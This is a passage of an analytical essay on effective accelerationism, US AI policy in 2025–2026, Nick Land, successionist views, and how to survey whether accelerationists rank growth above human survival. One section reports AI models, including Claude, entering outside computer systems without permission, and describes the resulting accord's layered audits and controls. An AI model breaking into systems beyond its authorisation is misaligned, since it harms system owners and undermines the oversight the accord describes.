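The race with China is the official reason that comes closest to e/acc, because Verdon also argues that whoever slows down will lose to whoever doesn't. But a race gives a country a reason to hurry only while it has a rival. If China verifiably stopped developing advanced AI, the United States could slow down and still win, whereas someone who valued growth in intelligence for its own sake would want both countries to go faster. The plan also calls for stricter enforcement of the rules that keep advanced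 chips out of China. Those rules make sense to someone loyal to the United States, but someone loyal only to intelligence would have little reason to support them, because a chip does the same number of calculations in either country.

Trump's energy policy only partly fits e/acc, whose goal of capturing as much energy as possible gives no reason to prefer one energy source to another. In May 2025 he set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050, which followers of e/acc would applaud. Three months later his administration stopped work on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80% complete, until a judge let construction resume.

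Congress was less willing than Trump to block state regulation of AI. Public Notice's *The tech industry will come to regret its embrace of Trump* recounts how Senator Ted Cruz tried to punish states that regulated AI, and how both parties objected so strongly that Republican leaders soon dropped the idea. A second attempt, in a military spending bill, failed because other Republicans resisted it. Trump then issued an order against state AI laws without Congress in December 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by again giving "national and economic security and dominance" as the reasons for American leadership.

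### The 2026 accord

By the summer of 2026 the administration was doing some of what Vance had mocked. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews the most advanced AI systems. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected that officials were keeping the framework confidential and asked Trump to publish it.

Then AI models began breaking into other people's computers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'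 Safety Accord*, explains, the companies promised four layers of control:

- controls on each frontier model during training and use, covering its alignment, unauthorized hacking, and cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find

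The accord is a list of precautions, so the case for speed that day came from Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. He called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Sacks treated it as settling the matter and announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start".

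Whether the accord slows AI down depends on when the audits happen. Suppose a company produces a new model every six months and each audit takes one month. If the company can start its next model during the audit, every model arrives a month late, but the gap between models is still six months. If it has to wait for the audit to end, the gap grows to seven months, and after five years it has produced eight models instead of ten. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to wait at all.

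The accord therefore slows the accelerationist programme very little. But its signatories conceded that companies building the most powerful AI need outsiders to check on them, which accelerationists used to dispute. They also accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which would be a practical defeat for accelerationists.

A follower of Verdon has a different reason to dislike the accord. Verdon's greatest fear is that a few companies or a single government will control AI, and six of the most powerful companies in the industry have agreed to meet regularly and set standards for AI safety, with the president's approval. Horowitz said he was backing Trump for the sake of startups, but a startup with 20 employees would find an internal safety team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee much harder to afford than Google does. The accord applies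 only to companies that train or deploy frontier models, so this won't affect most startups, but it will affect any that hope to compete with the six.

Signing the accord is poor evidence of anyone's deepest values. A techno-optimist would sign it to protect people, but someone who ranked growth above human survival could sign it too, because an AI that breaks into its developer's computers is unreliable and a pandemic would be bad for growth.

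### The "decel president"

Long before the accord, some writers thought accelerationists had made a bad bargain. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* calls Trump a "decel", the movement's own insult, although its followers had celebrated him. The article opens by describing accelerationists as methodically shooting off their own toes.

The summary on the news site Techmeme, *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"*, lists Emanuel Maiberg's grievances as a brain drain and tariffs that hurt technology companies. His article was online by mid-December 2025, more than nine months before the accord, so it can't be a response to Trump's turn towards AI safety.

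Tariffs raise the price of the steel, copper and transformers that data centers need. But Trump exempted computers and chips from the broadest tariffs in April 2025, and construction continued very quickly. The New Yorker's profile of Nick Land, which appears in full as Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), attributes almost 40% of American economic growth in 2025 to building AI infrastructure. The loss of scientists to other countries could do more harm in the long run, because a physicist who moves to Europe takes decades of future work along, and that loss won't appear in this year's figures.

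Kang (2025), in *From A.I. to Chips, Big Tech Is Getting What It Wants*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion at the end of December 2025. She acknowledges that Trump began his term by imposing tariffs and continuing the government's attempt to break up Meta, but finds that he went on to back policies that let the industry grow "unfettered", which worried some conservatives. Kang and Maiberg can both be right, because a president can be very good for companies that build AI and bad for science. Maiberg's complaint is strongest against people who wanted all technology to advance faster. It is weaker against investors who mainly wanted, and got, lighter rules for their own companies.

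### Land's renewed fame

While accelerationists argued over Trump, Land became better known than ever. In October 2025 the television host Tucker Carlson spent close to half an hour discussing him with a guest, Conrad Flynn, who said that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley" and that people there were building demons with AI. Soon Land was "suddenly everywhere", according to Spike Art Magazine. *Monitoring the Situation #3* (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), a podcast from Andreessen's firm, had also just devoted a segment to him. Its subtitle, "Who Is Nick Land?", suggests that many listeners in the technology industry still did not know who he was.

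In Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land*, Land says he has "no idea" whether his influence is as large as Flynn claims, and that he isn't in regular contact with anyone in the industry. He also rejects the idea that his work caused the AI boom, because he thinks his ideas and the boom both come from the same future.

A few months later, Land spent a week in San Francisco with people in technology. The New Yorker profile on Kritik Bakış describes a party for him in a mansion, hosted by the founder of Midjourney, which makes an image-generating AI. About 100 people came, and many of those who followed Land out to a fire pit afterwards mentioned working for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked him why anyone should have children, or bother with politics, if humanity is doomed. The musician Grimes asked whether people could direct AI towards human ends or whether it would eat the universe.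 Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

The party is the clearest case of people who build AI listening to someone who accepts the ranking claim. But Grimes had just told Land that she felt an urge to "make it stop", and the writer found the others starstruck and unsure about what they were building, and didn't notice much right-wing sympathy. People also go to hear a famous pessimist for reasons other than agreeing with him. The party shows that Land has become respectable in San Francisco, but not how many guests would put machines ahead of human survival.

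Land briefly endorsed e/acc in August 2023, tweeting "I like e/acc". According to Mother Jones, he has acknowledged that his approval risks "cursing" the movement. He has never explained which parts he likes, and he can hardly like all of them. When Sobchak asked him about the present moment in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, he answered that "The acceleration isn't progress" but "a kind of entropy with speed attached", and that structures are disintegrating faster than anyone can understand. The founders of e/acc also connect acceleration with entropy, but they think the entropy makes something better possible.

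Land doesn't claim Trump's government as his own work either. In his blogging years he had given up on elections and advised people to escape democratic politics, but an election then brought a coalition much like his old allies close to power. He told Compact that this was "a shock" and that he couldn't pretend it was "some kind of prophetic vindication". Some writers, including d'Ancona in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, present him as a force behind the age of AI, but by his own account his political forecast failed.

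### Whether accelerationism governs or has faded

Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, made the most direct case that accelerationism had taken power. In *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (2025), he argues that the ideology unites the far right and technology billionaires, who would otherwise be unlikely allies. His main example is DOGE, the project in which Musk cut the federal workforce and, in Metcalf's account, began to replace civil servants with AI. Metcalf thinks the allies want to change society too fast for voters to object, and he quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who in 2010 praised technology as an "alternative to politics".

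Metcalf argues persuasively that speed is a way to avoid consent. If an agency fires thousands of people in a week and a court takes six months to rule against it, many of those people will have found other jobs by then. But he defines accelerationism as hastening the collapse of existing institutions, which fits terrorists and perhaps DOGE much better than Andreessen, who wants a government that leaves companies alone. He also writes that the billionaires seem to think the best outcome is for machines to replace humanity, directly below a passage from Andreessen's manifesto about machines that work for us. Andreessen might be wrong about the machines, or insincere, but Metcalf would need to show that.

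He also attributes the cuts to biomedical research to a belief that AI will soon replace most scientists. Maiberg, however, counted the loss of scientists as deceleration. Because the two writers disagree on whether losing scientists is a goal of accelerationism or its opposite, the term doesn't help much in explaining the cuts. Hostility to universities would be a simpler explanation.

By September 2026 the accusation had grown. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, writes that people who expect "posthumans" to succeed our species are "now in power". She calls their beliefs an "AI cult" and classes them, along with Land's Dark Enlightenment, as a form of "technofascism". Her leading example is Musk, who has enormous wealth and influence and does talk about preserving the light of consciousness. But Musk also spent years warning that AI might destroy humanity,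 which suggests that he cares whether it survives. Believing in mind uploading or machine consciousness doesn't commit anyone to the claim that growth outranks human survival. Buterin, for example, hopes that people will merge with machines because he wants humanity to survive.

The critical theorist Alberto Toscano is more cautious about how much influence ideas have. In *Capitalising on Catastrophe* (2026), he asks whether technofascism is a new pattern of capitalist power, focusing mainly on what companies build. His chief example is Palantir, whose software helps governments combine their data and track people. He warns that it is "tempting to over-emphasise" what the technology right says, because many of the tools came into use under both liberal and conservative governments. After the Democrats swept the midterm elections in November 2026, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told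 Politico that he had been a Democrat his whole life. If Toscano is right, reading e/acc's founding notes is a poor way to understand Washington, since the companies would be selling the same software even without those notes.

Other uses of the word have even less to do with the founding notes. In *Failing the Future*, Leicht uses "accelerationists" for one side in the fight over AI campaign money. Leading the Future, a political fund that Andreessen's firm helped finance, attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety law. The attacks brought Bores new donations and support. Leicht worries, from the accelerationists' point of view, that other moderates will now see a fight with them as free publicity.

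In September 2026 an X account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of Trump with the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) takes this as a sign that e/acc has returned to the center of the debate. The post shows that officials share the movement's opposition to effective altruism, but people can oppose effective altruism without sharing e/acc's wish to follow the will of the universe. Governments can also support light regulation of AI without adopting e/acc. In 2026 every member of the G20, including China and Russia, endorsed an American proposal for such regulation, and it is very unlikely that all of those governments had adopted e/acc.

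Benjamin Noys, who named accelerationism and criticized it, thinks the movement is close to dead. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), the preface to a new edition of *Malign Velocities*, he observes that fewer and fewer people claim the position in debates, and that what remains of it on the left has become more sober. He thinks it failed partly because it didn't think critically about technology and replaced a fear of machines with an equally unthinking love of them. The podcaster Justin Murphy said something similar about the right after hearing Land talk with Curtis Yarvin at Land's San Francisco party. He said the two "sounded like old fogeys" and that the evening proved the Dark Enlightenment was over, because so much of what its readers wanted had already happened.

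Noys makes an exception for e/acc, which he says has "reappeared in the upper levels of the corporate world". His obituary is for the left-wing theorists and their manifestos, so it is compatible with much of what Metcalf and Maréchal fear. He differs from them over how much the ideas matter to the people in charge. The policies of 2025 and 2026 are what a reader of Andreessen's manifesto would expect, at least until the government began reviewing models and asking for auditors. They show no influence from the part of e/acc that came from Verdon's physics.

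## How many accelerationists put growth above human survival

The only available figure comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who summarizes AI news and takes the risk of human extinction very seriously. In December 2023, soon after *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, Mowshowitz discussed a view he attributed to Verdon, that it would be fine for AI to kill everyone. He wrote that, according to surveys, "perhaps roughly 15%" of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles agreed. He mentioned the figure partly in fairness to the other 85%, and urged them to drop the label and say what they believed instead.

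### What a 15% result can tell us

Mowshowitz doesn't give the question, the number of people who answered or the date, and no full report of the surveys seems to be public. They may have been Twitter polls, since he is describing Twitter users. Anyone with an account can vote in these polls, and Twitter hides who voted, so the pollster can't check whether the voters call themselves accelerationists.

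It isn't clear what the 15% agreed with, either. Mowshowitz first writes that Verdon supports actions he thinks are likely to kill all humans, then that Verdon thinks this would be good, and later that Verdon would pursue growth even at "the risk of human extinction". These are different beliefs, since someone can accept a risk of extinction without thinking extinction would be good.

Even a perfectly worded poll would leave a lot of doubt if it was small. Suppose 15 out of 100 people chosen at random say yes. A standard formula gives the range of true shares that fit this result reasonably well:

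[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share who said yes, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The range is about 9% to 23%. It would be 5% to 36% if 3 out of 20 people had said yes, and 13% to 17% if 150 out of 1,000 had.

The formula assumes a random sample, but people choose whether to vote in a Twitter poll, so the result can be biased however many people vote. Suppose 10,000 people use the label, and 500 of them, or 5%, would accept human extinction. If 10% of those 500 vote but only 3% of the others do, there will be 50 votes for accepting extinction and 285 against, so the poll will show about 15% in favor. The true share could also be 30%, or 3,000 people, if people with an unpopular opinion tend to keep quiet. If 2% of those 3,000 vote and 5% of the other 7,000 do, there will be 60 votes for and 350 against, again about 15% in favor.

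Some of the voters may have been joking. In a Twitter conversation transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (diyhpl.us, 2023), Verdon recalls that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit". People who enjoy annoying AI safety advocates might also say in a poll that they favor extinction when they don't. If the true share were 5%, about one in ten of the other voters would have to answer this way to raise the result to 15%.

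Even honest answers about human extinction can be hard to interpret. A commenter on the LessWrong post *unpicking extinction* says the word makes people imagine violence, and that anyone who would murder him could hardly be a worthy successor. But he sees nothing bad in all of humanity gradually turning into something else, even though a biologist might record that as the end of *Homo sapiens*. If asked whether human extinction would be acceptable, he could answer yes or no depending on which ending he had in mind.

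*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, reports that about 78% of a small sample of Americans said human extinction would be bad. If more than a fifth of ordinary people don't call extinction bad, then 15% of e/acc's followers accepting it would not make them unusual. Some of those Americans may have misunderstood the question or felt unusually negative about humanity that day, but the same is true of the people on Twitter.

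### What Verdon has said about human survival

Mowshowitz was much surer that Verdon put growth above human survival than that his followers did. So was Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky wondered what he and Verdon could debate, since they seemed to agree about which actions would lead to which outcomes. He thought they disagreed only about whether the outcome was good, as Verdon believed, or terrible.

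Verdon's defenders think he and his critics disagree about facts. One defender, whose opinion a commenter posted under Mowshowitz's article, makes the harmony claim that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because he believes in markets and because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The defender adds that if an asteroid killed every human, e/acc would consider it good that conscious AIs survived.

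Many people who love humanity could agree about the asteroid, because in that case the machines' survival doesn't require any human deaths. A man can likewise hope his books will outlive him without wanting to die for them. The claim that growth outranks human survival applies only when the two conflict.

Another commenter quoted a statement that would help distinguish the two readings. The speaker predicts that AIs of almost any design will care about other minds for their own sake, and promises to back off if someone convinces him otherwise. The commenter accepted the statement, with caveats. Someone who makes that promise puts human survival first and is merely optimistic about AI. Verdon often makes similar optimistic predictions, so which reading fits him depends on whether he would also make the promise.

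Lex Fridman came close to asking Verdon this on his podcast in December 2023, when he asked whether Verdon worried that AI would replace humans. Verdon said people may "dilute" themselves, with AIs doing much of the work, but would most likely merge with AI to some degree and live alongside other AIs that have no tie to biology. He also spoke of a "responsibility to the future humans we could carry" if civilization grows. This counts against Mowshowitz's reading, because someone who thought human extinction would be good would have little reason to feel responsible for future humans.

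Fridman then raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that natural selection favors AIs over humans and could drive humans extinct. Verdon replied that this selection happens through the market, where companies keep running the AIs that people find useful. He argued that AIs should therefore become friendlier, for the same reason that wolves became dogs. He added that he wasn't sure that AIs alone would outcompete people working with AIs.

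The comparison with dogs works only while people control the breeding. People and their companies now pay for nearly all AI, so an AI that customers hate won't last long. If AIs came to run companies that mostly traded with each other, selection would favor whatever those companies would pay for. People might then be in the position of the wolves that were bred into dogs. Dogs have done extremely well, but they had no say in how they changed, and breeders have given some of them faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

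Verdon refused to estimate the probability that AI will kill all or most people. He argued that evolution has made us dwell on frightening futures, and that civilization is chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an error starts at size δ₀, it grows to roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

after time t, where λ is a constant called the Lyapunov exponent. An error that doubles every two days will be about 33,000 times as large after a month, which is why nobody can forecast next month's weather day by day.

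But chaos doesn't rule out probabilities. Nobody knows whether it will snow in Montreal on a particular day next January, but it probably will at some point in the month. Verdon made such a judgment himself a few minutes later, when he said that a small group seizing control of AI was much more likely than the disasters in science fiction. If civilization is too chaotic for anyone to say how likely AI is to kill us, it is also too chaotic for him to promise, as he did to Fridman, that "the market will exhibit caution".

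Mowshowitz reports that Verdon backed out of a debate with Hendrycks and turned down another with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, in ML Street Talk's *Showdown between e/acc leader and doomer*, and the hosts list human values among the topics. Verdon has since said that he saves his nuanced arguments for longer conversations, so his interviews are probably a better guide to his views than his tweets.

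In July 2026 he told Hsu that he wanted "a symbiotic outcome", in which neither people nor AIs are parasites on the other. He still expected a mixture of modified humans, people merged with machines, and machines on their own, and said "I'm just at peace with all these paths". He thought nobody could stop them, but that people could avoid causing "unnecessary suffering on the way there".

Verdon thinks that people who don't change will die out, and he wants the process that would outcompete them to go faster. That goes further than being at peace with the outcome. Many old people are at peace with dying, but most of them aren't working to bring it forward. Verdon says he would "absolutely" upload his own mind and doesn't need to live forever, so at least he isn't asking others to accept something he rejects for himself.

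Later in the same interview, a filmmaker asked Verdon whether he would want China to pause AI development too if the United States did. This was another good test, since someone who wanted intelligence to grow wherever it could might hope that China would continue. Verdon predicted that China would secretly continue whatever it promised, but he didn't say what he wanted. He also answered with a prediction when Fridman asked about replacement.

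Verdon's own views are also hard to determine. He told the filmmaker that Beff Jezos was an "instrumental character". He said that because Twitter rewarded extreme opinions at the time, he had deliberately taken the position furthest from the prevailing one to pull the debate towards the middle. His most alarming tweets are therefore weak evidence of what he thinks. But he also has reasons to sound gentle to a documentary crew, because he runs a company and hopes to win people over.

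Mowshowitz probably goes too far in saying that Verdon thinks human extinction would be good. In both interviews Verdon prefers and expects a future that includes people. But he treats their survival as a likely result of growth, never as a condition for pursuing it. This position is weaker than the claim that growth outranks human survival, though the difference would matter little if his prediction were wrong.

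### The camps described on LessWrong

In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, even people who followed these arguments closely couldn't agree on whether e/acc still existed. One called it "a brief meme, which died", and said the large e/acc meetups in London had stopped, though smaller ones continued under other names. Another thought the movement had faded because its followers had nothing to do except post on Twitter. A third, who was inspired by Beff Jezos, said many like-minded people were still on the platform but didn't always use the label.

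One participant sorted e/acc's supporters into three camps. The first agrees with Nick Land that humans deserve to be replaced. The second follows Jezos, sees opponents of AI as the successors of the people who blocked nuclear power, and calls for acceleration "at all costs" mainly because it makes a better slogan. The third wants open-source AI and suspects that regulation is a way for a few companies and officials to gain power. The participant thought the third camp was the largest and Land's the smallest, but admitted to guessing and called Land's camp "(I like to believe) small".

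Others in the discussion made similar guesses. One called those who want AI to succeed humanity "a relatively small, fairly wacky group". Another thought a few people in e/acc hope to transform humanity with technology, while far more expect only better medicine, economic growth and a stronger military.

These guesses agree fairly well with each other and with Mowshowitz's figure, but they aren't independent. The participants read many of the same posts and mostly meet accelerationists online, where the loudest are the easiest to notice. Many LessWrong users also fear AI, so an accelerationist might not be frank with them. The discussion does show that several different beliefs share the label, because people who hold them explained them there, but we can't infer from it how common each belief is.

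If the label is dying, the share of its users who accept human extinction could rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 people use the label and 150 of them would accept extinction. If 700 of the other 850 drop it but only 50 of the 150 do, the share rises from 15% to 40%. The movement would look much more extreme in a poll, even though the number of people in it who accept extinction had fallen to 100.

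People can also hold this belief without identifying with e/acc. One "pro-AI" participant who doesn't use the label would rather people tried to create the most powerful things they could, even if it ended in catastrophe, than settle into a long decline. The participant said that stopping just before building such minds would make "a terrible story". This person doesn't expect extinction and supports safety research, but in this remark they put achievement above safety without appealing to physics. A survey of people with "e/acc" in their profiles would leave them out.

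### Successionists

People who would accept or welcome AI taking humanity's place are called "successionists". Some of them are much more prominent than anyone in e/acc's founding circle, and their views are older than the movement. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument at a party between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page said digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for favoring humans over machines.

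Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that succession to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting it. One of the LessWrong participants says he represents a more real strand of thought than e/acc. But neither Sutton nor Page clearly puts growth above human survival. Page combined substrate neutrality with optimism. He objected to discrimination against machines and, by Tegmark's account, expected things to go well if people left digital minds free.

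The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella comes closer. He uses the phrase "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He holds events to discuss what would make an AI worthy. Vox's reporter attended a symposium in Manhattan in September 2025, where some people hoped to merge with machines. A researcher from a major AI company went further and told the reporter that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with humans not surviving at all, because AIs learn from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

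His reason, which is unrelated to energy, seems to be that he values something human and thinks the machines would preserve it. That would be a strange sort of survival. A murdered woman's letters may preserve some of her spirit, but nobody would tell her family that this is a reason not to mind her death.

Successionists don't have to be accelerationists, either. If a successor has to be worthy, it matters which one people build, and a race between companies is a poor way to choose. Faggella has argued for international governance of advanced AI for this reason. Although he may rank a good enough machine above humanity, he could support rules that Marc Andreessen, who wants people to flourish, would oppose.

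Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, has said that only a small number of people believe humans should make way for AI, but that they hold very influential positions. He is well placed to meet such people, but he strongly disagrees with them and gives no count. If he is right, their positions matter more than their percentage. In a laboratory with 3,000 employees, 1% would be 30 people, who might have little influence over AI if they worked on billing but could have a great deal if they decided when a model was safe enough to release.

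At least one person in the industry, the man at the symposium, is willing to say such things to a stranger. But people who go to an event about worthy successors are far more likely than their colleagues to hold his view, so we can't infer from his remark how many of them agree with him.

### Why forecasts of extinction don't measure approval

There are much better surveys of AI researchers, but they don't measure how many put growth above human survival. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led a large one in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 more than 2,700 researchers took part, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, was about 5%.

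A researcher's forecast doesn't show what she wants. Yudkowsky and Land both expect machines to take over from humans if nobody stops them, so they might give similarly high probabilities of a takeover, although Yudkowsky has spent decades trying to prevent one and Land welcomes it. Andreessen would presumably give a very low probability. So might someone who would choose machines over humans if forced to, but who trusts markets to prevent that conflict.

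Grace's survey also has a question about how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI will be. It gives human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. That example makes sense for most people, but a researcher who would welcome extinction has no obvious way to say so.

Surveys of people who read about AI have the same gap. Scott Alexander surveys readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, every year, and many of them follow the debate over AI closely. *2022 ACX Survey Results* (2022), which had 7,341 responses, includes a question about the percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100, but none about whether readers would mind. The highlights in *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) cover topics from long COVID to the right punishment for shoplifters, but not AI successors or human extinction.

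It would be easy to add the question to a survey like Alexander's, but the survey might reach too few accelerationists. The 2025 survey had 5,975 respondents. If 1% of them used the e/acc label, that would be about 60 people. If nine of those 60 accepted human extinction, the 95% interval for the share who accept it would run from about 8% to 26%.

### A better survey

A better survey would randomly select people whose accounts had "e/acc" in their profiles at the end of 2023, when the label was most fashionable, whether or not they still used it. The researchers would pay them to answer, and would put the same questions to a sample of the general public and to employees of AI companies. Everyone would answer in private, since few employees who don't mind if humanity ends would say so if their managers could read their answers.

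To detect joke answers, the researchers could add a question that no sincere accelerationist would answer yes to, such as whether the best future would contain nothing but black holes. If 8% of respondents said yes, the researchers would have reason to suspect that a similar share had joked on other questions.

The main survey question has to rule out a future with both people and machines, or respondents will choose that future, as Verdon does. It also has to specify whether machines kill people, the population dwindles peacefully, or each person gradually turns into a machine. Many people who would accept the gradual change would be horrified by the killing.

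The question must also describe the machines. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander writes that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly separate individuals, and he wonders whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. Some people might accept successors for the sake of happiness. One Astral Codex Ten reader suspects that natural selection has so far produced more bad experiences than good ones, and thinks only intelligent beings could reverse that balance, by intervening in the process or replacing it. That reason for accepting successors would no longer hold if the machines were miserable or felt nothing.

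The researchers could therefore write six versions, combining the three ways for people to disappear with machines that are either happy or unconscious, and give each respondent one at random. Showing everyone all six would require fewer respondents, but many of them would notice the pattern and try to look consistent. If the true share were about 15%, measuring it to within three percentage points would take roughly 540 people per version, or more than 3,200 in total. Measuring it to within seven points would take only 100 per version, which may be more realistic since some people think the movement is dead.

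The differences between the versions would matter more than any single percentage. If 15% chose happy machines but hardly anyone chose unconscious ones, most of the 15% would care about welfare and not about growth. If 15% chose the machines in every version, they would accept the ranking claim even when it meant murder. The version with a peaceful ending and unconscious machines is the best single test, because it removes both the violence that might put an accelerationist off and the happiness that might win over a utilitarian:

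"Suppose only two futures are possible. In the first, people go on living good lives for a billion years, but civilization's energy use and intelligence never rise above today's levels. In the second, people have fewer and fewer children until the last person dies peacefully, and machines far more intelligent than any human spread across the galaxy and use the energy of its stars, but feel nothing. Which would you choose?"
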